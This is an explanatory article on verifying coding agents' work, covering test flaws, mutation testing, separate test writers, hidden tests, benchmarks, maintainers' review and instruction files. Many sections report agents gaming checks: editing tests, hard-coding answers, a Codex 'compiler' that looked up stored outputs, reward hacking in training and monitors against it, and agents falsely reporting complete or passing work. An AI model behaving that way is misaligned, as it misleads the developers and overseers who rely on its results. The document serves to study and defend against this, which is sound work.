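Kadam's experiments show how a model can fit its code to a check. One technique repeatedly sent the model a code analyser's complaints and asked for a revision. Kadam compared it with generating several solutions and selecting the best, using the same number of calls to the model. The repeated feedback did better only on the number of issues counted by that same analyser, and a separate model rated the resulting code lower for all four of the models tested. Many published studies would miss such an effect, because only 70 of the 628 that Kadam reviewed measured any kind of quality beyond the one they set out to improve.

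Other experiments found that security got worse with repeated revision. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) put ten programs through ten rounds of revision under each of four kinds of prompt, and vulnerabilities often increased, even when the prompt asked for better security. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), which studied 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o, the model sometimes removed input validation while improving something else. Security declined in 28.6% of the chains whose prompts explicitly asked for hardening. Vague requests to improve the code also do little good. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), a program that was still wrong after three or four rounds of such requests was very unlikely to become right, and one model's code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

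The models in the two security experiments had no firm outside check on security. The results show that asking a model again is a poor substitute for such a check, but they don't show that correction through checks makes code insecure. An agent that fixes the double refund by rewriting the function could remove the code that checks who may request a refund, and the unit tests would still pass. Rerunning every check after each repair, not only the one that failed, would catch more errors like this.

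Linters and other automatic checks miss some kinds of code decay. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs to meet new requirements. A measure of structural erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Duplicated code grew by 96%, but the density of violations of fixed code patterns, which is what a linter reports, grew by only 0.3%.

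### When the check is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the tests accept all correct work. If they reject half of it (t = 0.5), the wrong share of accepted work in the 60% example rises from 6.25% to 11.8%, because fewer correct changes pass while the same number of wrong ones do. In a loop, the agent can also respond to a false rejection by changing code that was already correct. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) makes this point about tests that agents write for themselves, where a mistaken expectation can redirect the whole repair.

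Even carefully checked tests reject correct code surprisingly often. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark for coding agents. Three experts had screened each of its 500 problems, which came from real Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that were not in the description. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct solution with any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that were not in the description.

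The 59.4% figure applies to problems that OpenAI selected because a model often failed them, so it overstates how common such flaws are across the benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not select may contain more. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of those have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

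When an agent fails a test, the test may be wrong, though people tend to blame the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own benchmark's checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. The team had initially blamed the model for all but one. Zhang and colleagues found that checks written by models also err mainly by rejecting correct work, while the official checks that come with benchmarks more often accept wrong work. On Terminal-Bench, the checks their system wrote accepted only 45% of the official solutions. When an agent keeps failing one test, the developer should therefore read the test before giving the agent another instruction.

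### Testing the tests

The easiest precaution is to run a new test before the fix. The shop's test for repeated requests should fail on the old refund function, with a message about two payments, and pass on the new one. If it passes on both, it isn't testing the fault. Similarly, the system in *Veritas* runs each new check on the untouched starting state and has the model rewrite any check that passes. Another precaution is to run the check on something known to work. *TinyMonOS* recommends this because a failure sometimes means only that the check couldn't observe the system.

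*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) finds that pull requests made with agents update or delete existing tests less often than those made without them. It suggests asking agents to review the tests linked to the code they change, and checking that each edited test still contains an assertion, the statement that compares the result with the right answer. Without an assertion, a test can run the refund function and pass without checking either payment.

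This is also why coverage, the share of code that the tests run, is a poor measure of what they would catch. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which the share of code that mature tests ran was up to 51 percentage points higher than the share whose results they checked.

Mutation testing measures the tests more directly. A tool makes copies of a working program with small faults, called mutants, for instance by replacing "greater than" with "less than" or changing a returned value, and runs the tests on each one. If a mutant passes every test, the tests have a gap, unless the change doesn't affect what the program does. At the shop, a mutant might skip the comparison of reference numbers. If every test still passes, the tests would not catch that mistake before it affected customers' refunds.

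The share of seeded faults that pass the tests gives a rough estimate of f. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) seeded faults in 145 past pull requests to three widely used Python projects. Excluding seeded changes that may not have been faults, the existing tests missed at least 22% of the faults in SciPy, 26% in Qiskit and 79% in pandas. If an agent gets 60% of its changes right, about an eighth of the accepted work would be wrong at the lowest rate and about a third at the highest. These rates are probably too high for the projects as a whole, because the researchers chose pull requests that the tests did not fully cover. Seeded faults are also simpler than many mistakes agents make.

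### Who writes the tests

An agent that has just written faulty code is in a poor position to test it. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to write tests for short programming tasks. When the prompt contained the task description and correct code, 73.9% of the tests were accurate, meaning that a correct program would pass them. When faulty code replaced the correct code, the figure fell to 47.1%. Tests written from the description alone were almost as accurate as those written with correct code. On 41 tasks from real projects, models shown correct code detected 13.5% of the bugs, compared with 7.1% for models shown the faulty version. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers chose those 41 tasks because models could write at least some valid tests for them.

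A newer model has the same problem. Charoosaei and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 pull requests with seeded faults and had it write tests for the changed lines. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the generated test required that error. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their faults at the end of the project history the researchers followed.

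Part of this comes from the procedure, in which the model had to revise each test until it passed. Many test-generating tools work this way. A test that reveals a bug has to fail on the faulty code, so a tool that keeps only passing tests discards every test that reveals one. If the shop's agent wrote tests this way for the original refund function, it could easily produce one that expects two payments after a repeated request.

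One remedy is to have a separate agent write tests from the specification before seeing the code. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this on three small web services with 46 seeded faults, after preregistering their method and two main hypotheses. One agent built each service and wrote its own tests. Another, using the same model but without the builder's conversation, wrote tests from the specification, then read the code and added more. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults, and the separate tester's detected 95.4%. In every run, the builder had written correct code but left parts of it untested.

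Two of the faults closely resemble the shop's problem. The service used a key to recognise repeated payments, and one fault tied that key to the customer's login session instead of to the customer, so a payment repeated after logging in again would go through twice. The other was a similar mistake with page markers in lists. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the separate tester caught them in six of the ten cases. But most of the 46 faults made no difference to the comparison, and on one service the two sets of tests did equally well. A tester model from another company did no better than the builder's tests, but the experiment included only one such model, so we can't tell whether the different company or a weaker tester explains the result.

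Sion and April also kept the separate tests hidden from the builder. Teams can do the same with acceptance tests, which decide whether a change is good enough to merge. An agent can't fit its code to tests it has never seen, so a change that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones suggests that the visible ones are too easy to satisfy. Hiding tests conflicts with giving specific messages, because a detailed failure report reveals the hidden test. In the experiment, the builder saw the input that caused a failure and the resulting behaviour, but never the test's code. A stricter team could hold some tests back until the end and replace any whose results the agent has seen.

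Hidden tests can also fail correct programs. The separate tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because the researchers' software could not run some of the tests properly. After the researchers corrected for that, the tests would still have blocked a correct program in eight runs. Some tests required behaviour that the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the system could not encode. The researchers' mistake first came to light when the builder objected to a failure report, so an agent needs some way to dispute a test, and a person has to settle the dispute.

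Having different agents write the code and the tests doesn't protect against a mistake in the request itself. In *Verification Trap* (2026), researchers falsely told models that a list would always arrive in sorted order. Models writing tests from that prompt produced fewer tests with unsorted lists, the cases that would have exposed programs relying on the false statement. If the shop's developer mistakenly asks for a rule of one refund per order, one agent will build it, another will test for it, and every check will pass.

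## When an agent passes the checks without doing the job

The shop's developer wants every customer to get the right refund, once. No program can measure that directly, so the developer writes a test that sends the same request twice and counts the payments. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes every such check as a proxy for what people want. The proxy is incomplete partly because people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. For example, the developer may realise only after a complaint that refunds should go back to the card the customer paid with.

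Tests written for other purposes can match the agent's task even less closely. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution.

### Gaps, fitted code and interference

The agent had made an honest attempt at the original refund function, which passed because none of the tests repeated a request.

An agent can also fit its code to the tests it sees. If the test for repeated requests always uses order number 1001, the function could check for that number and pay that order once, but still pay other customers twice. More realistically, the agent might write code that handles only the exact situation in the test.

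Finally, an agent can interfere with the tests, for instance by changing the expected number of payments from one to two. The test then passes because it no longer checks what the developer wanted.

Test gaming means satisfying the checks without doing what the person wanted, and researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in training. "Gaming" describes code written just to pass the tests, or tampering with the checks, better than it describes an honest mistake that the tests miss, but the code alone often doesn't show which of these happened. When NIST, the US standards institute, measures gaming, it ignores the model's motives and asks only whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent. A team deciding whether to merge a change can do the same. The cause matters more when the team chooses a remedy, because extra tests can catch mistakes that the existing ones miss but won't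 help if the agent can edit them.

Gaps in the tests let through a lot of faulty code even when the agent isn't trying to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) took short programming tasks with about three tests each and checked solutions against a larger set of about 105 tests per task. During training, one small model produced 2,821 solutions that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Zhang confirmed that 47.57% of these contained real bugs, rather than failing because of quirks in the tests. The most common kind of false pass showed no sign of deliberate exploitation.

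### What a good check would need

*The Verification Horizon* judges checks by three criteria. Scalability means that the check is cheap enough to run as often as needed. Faithfulness is how much of the person's real intent it covers. Robustness means that its verdicts stay reliable on unusual work, and on work by a model that is getting better at satisfying it. The paper argues that each common kind of check meets only two:

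| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| A model acting as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Review by a human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

A well-written explanation doesn't affect whether code passes a unit test. A model acting as judge can read the request and consider whether the code is clear or the page looks right, but appearances can mislead it. The Qwen team trained a model to build web pages using judges that looked at source code and screenshots, and the model learned to write longer and longer code because length raised its score. A judge that scored recordings of the page in use avoided the problem.

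These ratings are rough. The paper's own experiments include many ways around unit tests, so calling them "relatively" robust is generous. Human review is faithful and robust only if the reviewer understands the code and has time to read it, and many reviewers no longer do. The criteria still help in choosing which checks to combine. The shop can run its payment tests on every change, have a model compare each change with the request, and reserve expert review for code that moves money.

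### How training rewards shortcuts

The Qwen team studied checks mainly as a source of rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and earns a reward when its code passes the tests. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely, even when that behaviour is a shortcut that passes the tests without doing the task.

The team built its tasks from real GitHub pull requests, so each already had a working fix. It removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where the task didn't need it, but agents using a model called Qwen-Turbo still tried shortcuts. They fitted code to visible tests in 30% of runs, though these runs passed less often than average (52% against 60%), perhaps because agents do this when stuck. They retrieved an existing solution in only 4% of runs, but 72% of those passed, so training would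 tend to encourage it.

The team then added a behaviour monitor to the training. It recorded the agent's commands, network requests and edits, compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward for runs that matched. Another model periodically inspected a sample of runs for new shortcuts, and recurring ones went onto the list.

The table shows the results, averaged over three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark. The paper calls a solution "hacked" if it passed the tests but triggered the monitor, and "clean" if it passed without triggering it. The last row is the sum of the other two.

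| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked solutions | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean solutions | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All solutions that passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more often but produced far fewer clean solutions, so a team that looked only at the pass rate would have preferred it.

The paper's introduction credits these gains to the monitor together with a quality judge, a model that checks before training whether each task's description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The judge found descriptions that relied on private Slack discussions, and tests that required a typo in the output. But the table compares training with and without the monitor, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed. In a separate experiment, removing the tasks that the judge rejected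 improved results on two of the three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

The monitor also supplied the measurements, so any shortcut it missed counted as clean. A model that had learned to avoid the listed patterns would therefore also have scored well. The regular search for new shortcuts reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

Weak tests don't always teach a model to exploit them. Zhang trained models on identical tasks, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the larger set. In the main experiment, the models trained on the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks. False passes were as common at the start of training as later, and the models had made the same kinds of mistake before any training. The result suggests that ordinary mistakes the tests miss do less damage in training than shortcuts a model can seek out.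 But the tasks were short and the models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, were tiny by current standards, so the result can't settle the question for large models.

### What carries over to a finished model

Most software teams don't train models, so a false pass on one task won't make their agent more likely to cheat on later ones. Within a task, the pressure to cheat comes from failure messages, retries, and any program that generates several solutions and keeps the one with the best score. The agent may also have learned to cheat during training.

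The percentages in the table therefore don't predict how often a finished agent will game a company's tests. Retrieving an existing fix is cheating on a benchmark, but the shop's refund function has no published fix to retrieve. When a known bug does have a public fix, a team may want the agent to copy it. A team also can't lower a model's reward once training is finished.

A team can record what the agent does and reject or flag any run in which the agent edited the tests. Before work starts, it can use the quality judge's questions to check whether the tests match the request. A new model will probably find weaknesses in the harness that the old one missed, so the team should recheck the harness after an upgrade, even if it worked well before.

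The outer loop can also encourage gaming. If the shop's developers judge harness changes only by whether they raise the pass rate, they will keep changes that help the agent game the checks as well as changes that help it do the job.

### Features that work alone and fail together

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible test results overstate the work of finished models. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from writing a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to writing an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, most of which try one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the features as a user would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping the results and filtering the groups,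 while a hidden test requires all three in one query.

The specification warns that users will combine features, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. The measure is simple:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode with several models. An outer program had the agents revise their work repeatedly, using one of three strategies to choose which version to develop. Nearly all the combinations ended with visible scores close to the maximum, but their hidden scores differed widely. When Claude Code ran Opus 4.6, its hidden score was about 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible score under all three strategies. The gap was generally larger for weaker models, so a team that switches to a cheaper model could see the same test results while the software gets worse.

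The gap also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the fuller analysis, the figure is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. Code size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21), since some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways.

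The most extreme case came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" just looked up each program's answer in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program kept the table instead because it selected by visible test score, and this happened without any retraining of the model.

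Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately, without the shared parts the features needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. At the shop, refunds, discount codes and loyalty points could each pass their own tests, but a customer who returns a discounted item bought partly with points could still get the wrong amount back.

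An agent that honestly tried and failed to make difficult features work together would produce the same gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. Their follow-up experiment suggests that such failures do happen. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely moved. The database result is also imprecise, because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points. Giving the agent more steps didn't reliably close the gap either.

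Close human guidance helps but can still miss faults that the tests don't cover. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for the unsupervised agents that used tree search. This comparison favors the supervised compiler, because about half of the hidden tests came from the test collection its developer had used. Nearly all its failures came from compiling invalid programs instead of reporting an error. The collection contained only valid programs, so neither the agent nor its supervisor had a test that would expose the fault.

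### When the request and the tests disagree

SpecBench can't cleanly separate gaming from honest failure. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved that problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written request. For example, a request might imply an answer of 2 while a test required 3. They told agents to follow the request, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any solution that passed had therefore broken the instructions.

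GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, single-file problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer.

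The experiment also compared several remedies. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% when the request was reworded to tell it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to adapt the code to pass it. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also reduced success on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved ordinary performance, but agents could still fit their code to the tests.

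Averaged over the models, letting agents retry after failures raised success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. If an agent can stop only when the tests pass, it has no honest way to finish a task with a faulty test. A better option was to let the agent flag the task for a person and stop. This reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

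Agents also game tasks that have honest solutions, not just artificial, impossible ones. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports that models asked to speed up code in realistic, difficult problems sometimes tampered with the evaluation or removed features to fake an improvement.

Newer models still do this. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of SWE-bench tasks with tests altered in the same style. This doesn't establish that cheating has increased since GPT-5, because the two studies may have used different instructions and tools. In one *SpecGuard* example, the agent was asked to preserve a security measure that gives a user's session a new identifier. A corrupted test conflicted with the measure, so the agent removed it and reported that all tests passed.

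Biyani and Dvijotham try to find such conflicts before the agent starts. One model turns the request into a precise specification without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into the same formal language, and the proof checker Lean determines whether the specification fails any of them. With Claude Fable 5, the system detected 72.8% of the altered tests and raised a false alarm on 4.0% of the unaltered tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected nine of 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, missed one and reached no conclusion on the other 12.

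A proof is only as reliable as the translations it depends on, and a manual audit found that 52 of 60 translations were faithful. The system also has no check on whether the request is right, so it can't detect a mistake that appears in both the request and the tests.

### Making checks harder to game

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built their benchmark on the assumption that the agent's code may try to defeat the grading. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and every step starts from the code the agent left after the last one. Agents can run public checks while they work, but in most tasks separate hidden tests decide the result. Several of the other defences would suit an ordinary team too:

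- A separate system rebuilds the program from its source code and runs the tests with restricted permissions, so the agent's code can't change the verdict or read the expected answers.
- The step fails if the program doesn't build or fewer tests run than expected, because an agent could otherwise pass by preventing the tests from running.
- For tasks that ask for faster code, the system generates new inputs when it grades the work, so stored answers are useless.

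The researchers also attacked their own checks. One attack stored an encryption function's outputs and reused them when inputs repeated, which made the function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They blocked it by changing the inputs on every timed call. The shop could do the same by asking an agent to pass the refund tests without fixing the refund function, working in a disposable copy of the code. If the agent succeeded, the tests would have a weakness to fix.

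These defences protect the verdict, but they don't make the agent's work correct. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. In a sample of final reports from nine models, for 52% of failed steps the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Most of these agents had plenty of time left. When an agent reported complete success, the step had failed 57% of the time. That rate ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7.

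Many of those reports were probably honest mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a web page layout task, one feature had two public tests and 22 hidden ones, and an agent that passed every public test still got that feature wrong. In successful runs, agents more often compared the program with something independent, such as the original application or an established test suite. The shop's agent could similarly compare its refunds with the payment company's records.

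Asking the agent whether it is gaming the tests is less dependable. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had models review their own runs for gaming whenever their scores improved. The share of gamed results fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of optimisation problems but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another. Having a different model look for gaming works better on small programs than on larger ones. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones.

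### Passing tests and being acceptable

Even code that passes well-protected tests may not be good enough to merge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review agents' work as they would any other contribution. Four maintainers of three widely used Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

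The maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted that estimate for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, which it measured by having them review human-written changes too. daily.dev's summary of the study lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures in the main functionality among the reasons for rejection. Tests could in principle have caught some of these faults, but others, such as confusing code, are harder to test for.

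The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. But the result does show that a team using those agents would have been wrong to merge code just because it passed the tests.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped write the grading criteria for the original version, and each task took about 40 hours of work. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading as a combination of hidden tests and the maintainers' criteria,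 which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. A solution scores zero if it fails a required criterion, called a blocker. Otherwise, it gets a weighted share of the points. Six models that scored within eight percentage points of one another on version 1.1 were almost 22 points apart on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

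If the 49.1% score is a plain average over solutions, at least 49.1% of them cleared every blocker, because the rest scored zero and none could score more than 100%. The share could be considerably higher, since many solutions may have lost points for lesser faults, so 49.1% is not necessarily the share of the model's work that maintainers would merge. Cognition also sells a coding agent. It chose difficult tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles routine changes.

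The company attributes the remaining failures to models struggling to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. For example, a refund function might pass every test, visible or hidden, but store its reference numbers in a way the rest of the shop's code can't use, so a maintainer would still reject it.

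## Making a correction last beyond one task

If a maintainer rejects the refund function because of where it stores its reference numbers, the agent can usually fix the function in the same session. But a new session starts without the maintainer's explanation, so an agent writing the loyalty-points code next week is as likely as before to make the same mistake.

Valenzuela, in *Seventeen comments*, describes a feature that an agent wrote. It passed its tests and then drew 17 review comments, none about a bug. They concerned names, conventions that the new code ignored, and requirements from other parts of the system. The agent could not have worked all of this out from the code, because the team was only partway through moving it to a newer pattern. After a round of fixes, reviewers opened six more threads about similar issues. Valenzuela then added the reviewers' reasons to the project's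 instruction file, which helped with later work but did not end the problem.

Other places to keep a correction include stored memory and skills. Stored memory is a set of notes that a program saves from past sessions and retrieves when they seem relevant. A skill is a written procedure for one kind of task, such as adding a payment method, which the agent opens when it needs it.

| Where the correction is kept | Who writes it | When the agent meets it | Can the agent ignore it? | How it goes stale |
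|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review comment | The reviewer | During that task | Yes, but the reviewer can refuse the change | It rarely outlasts the task |
| Instruction file | Developers, or an agent | At the start of every session | Yes | The code changes and the file doesn't |
| Stored memory | A program, from past sessions | When the program retrieves it | Yes | The user's preference changes and the old note remains |
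| Skill | Developers, or an agent | When it opens the skill | Yes, and it may never open it | The procedure changes |
| Enforced check | Developers, or an agent | When its work fails | No, but it may satisfy the check without fixing the problem | It blocks work that a newer convention allows |
| Further training | The model's maker | In every response | There is no text to ignore, but a trained habit can still fail | Conventions change and the weights don't |

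### Do instruction files improve the work?

According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median project's instruction files total 818 words, but a tenth of projects have more than 3,010. About half of all projects include a rule about verifying work before declaring it done.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the main controlled test in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran Codex on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini, and also tested Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Code running a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment on three Python projects, repeating each task three times.

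| Study and file | Agents | Tasks | Success rate | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, file generated by a model | Four agent and model pairs | 300 | Down 0.5 points | Cost up 20% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, file generated by a model | The same four | 138 | Down 2 points | Cost up 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' file | The same four | 138 | Up 2.4 points | Cost up by at most 19% |
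| Khatri, developers' file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 53.3% without, 55.6% with | No significant change in tool calls |
| Khatri, developers' file | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 17 | 58.8% without, 56.9% with | No meaningful change |

None of these changes in success rate is statistically significant. But developers' files did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038), which is a reason not to let an agent write the file unaided. Khatri's experiment is too small to settle much, since it would miss a true effect of 30 points more than 40% of the time, according to its own power analysis.

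Other studies have found benefits. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lulla and colleagues found that agents with an AGENTS.md file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens, the units of text used to price model use. Khatri suggests that the studies disagree because each tested a different company's agent, and a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or hopeless for another. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents from three companies, including Codex.

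The contents of the files probably matter more. In one of Khatri's projects, the file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, although the comparison covered only five tasks, too few to be sure. Gloaguen and colleagues, however, saw agents follow instructions that led them to run more tests and read more files, which costs money.

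Success rates may not have improved because the agents were failing for reasons other than missing information. In the four near misses Khatri examined, the cause was faulty design or wiring. Many of the files include an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help Gloaguen and colleagues' agents find the right code sooner. The experiments also measured only whether tests passed, so they would not have counted problems like those in Valenzuela's 17 review comments, which were all about code that passed. They are good evidence that a file won't make an agent a better programmer, but they can't show whether it helps the agent follow a team's conventions in new work. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only specific requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

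A badly worded file can make an agent's code worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word file with one rule to add idempotency keys, which are reference numbers like the shop's, and another to do exactly what the task asked, which didn't include adding keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It passed every test with a neutral file of the same length, so the wording caused the drop. The programs were small, each agent ran once per condition, and the tests favoured Dhuri's own reading of an ambiguous rule. But the shop could easily have the same problem if its file requires every payment operation to be safe to repeat, because an agent might then start rejecting refund requests from an older page that sends no reference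 number.

### Rules that agents ignore and rules that are out of date

Voria and colleagues checked whether agents' real commits followed the instruction files in 268 projects. They wrote scripts to test individual instructions, and could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant commit. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. They followed instructions about how to write code more often than those about testing. The estimates are rough, because the median instruction had only three relevant commits and about three in ten of the scripts the researchers inspected did not test the instruction correctly. Many instructions could not be tested at all. Following "Run the linter", for example, leaves no trace in the finished code.

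The opposite problem is an agent that follows a rule the team has abandoned. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

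Xu and Wu attribute this to how each source reaches the model. The harness presents the file as an instruction, but the code arrives as a tool result. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool results so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same ranking gives an outdated line in the file more authority than the code. Such lines are common, because teams seldom maintain these files. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were added.

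Xu and Wu's remedy is to write in the user's own instruction file that existing code takes precedence over documentation and that the agent should report any conflict. With this instruction, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, up from 4.2%, and all the tests passed. But in every project, the file was out of date rather than the code. The reverse is true just after the shop adopts reference numbers, when the rule is new and most of the code still lacks them. An agent following Xu and Wu's instruction would then copy the old fault. A team introducing a convention should write in the rule itself that it replaces what the code does now.

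### Long files and long sessions

Developers tend to add another rule after each mistake. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which instruction files more than tripled in length over their lifetimes, and older lines were less likely to be deleted. Lopopolo warns that giving an agent every rule at once can overwhelm it.

Length has a weaker measured effect than that warning suggests. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and detected no effect of the file's length, its order or conflicting instructions on the agent's compliance. This is consistent with Dhuri's result, where Claude Code was one of the three agents that coped with the clash. Gloaguen and colleagues also found no significant effect of length on success. A long file still costs money to process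 and takes time to maintain, and contradictions are harder to spot in it.

Long sessions are a more likely cause of forgotten rules. In McMillan's exploratory analysis, compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. Lopopolo reports, from experience with Codex rather than measurement, that early instructions can also be lost in compaction, when the harness shortens a long history.

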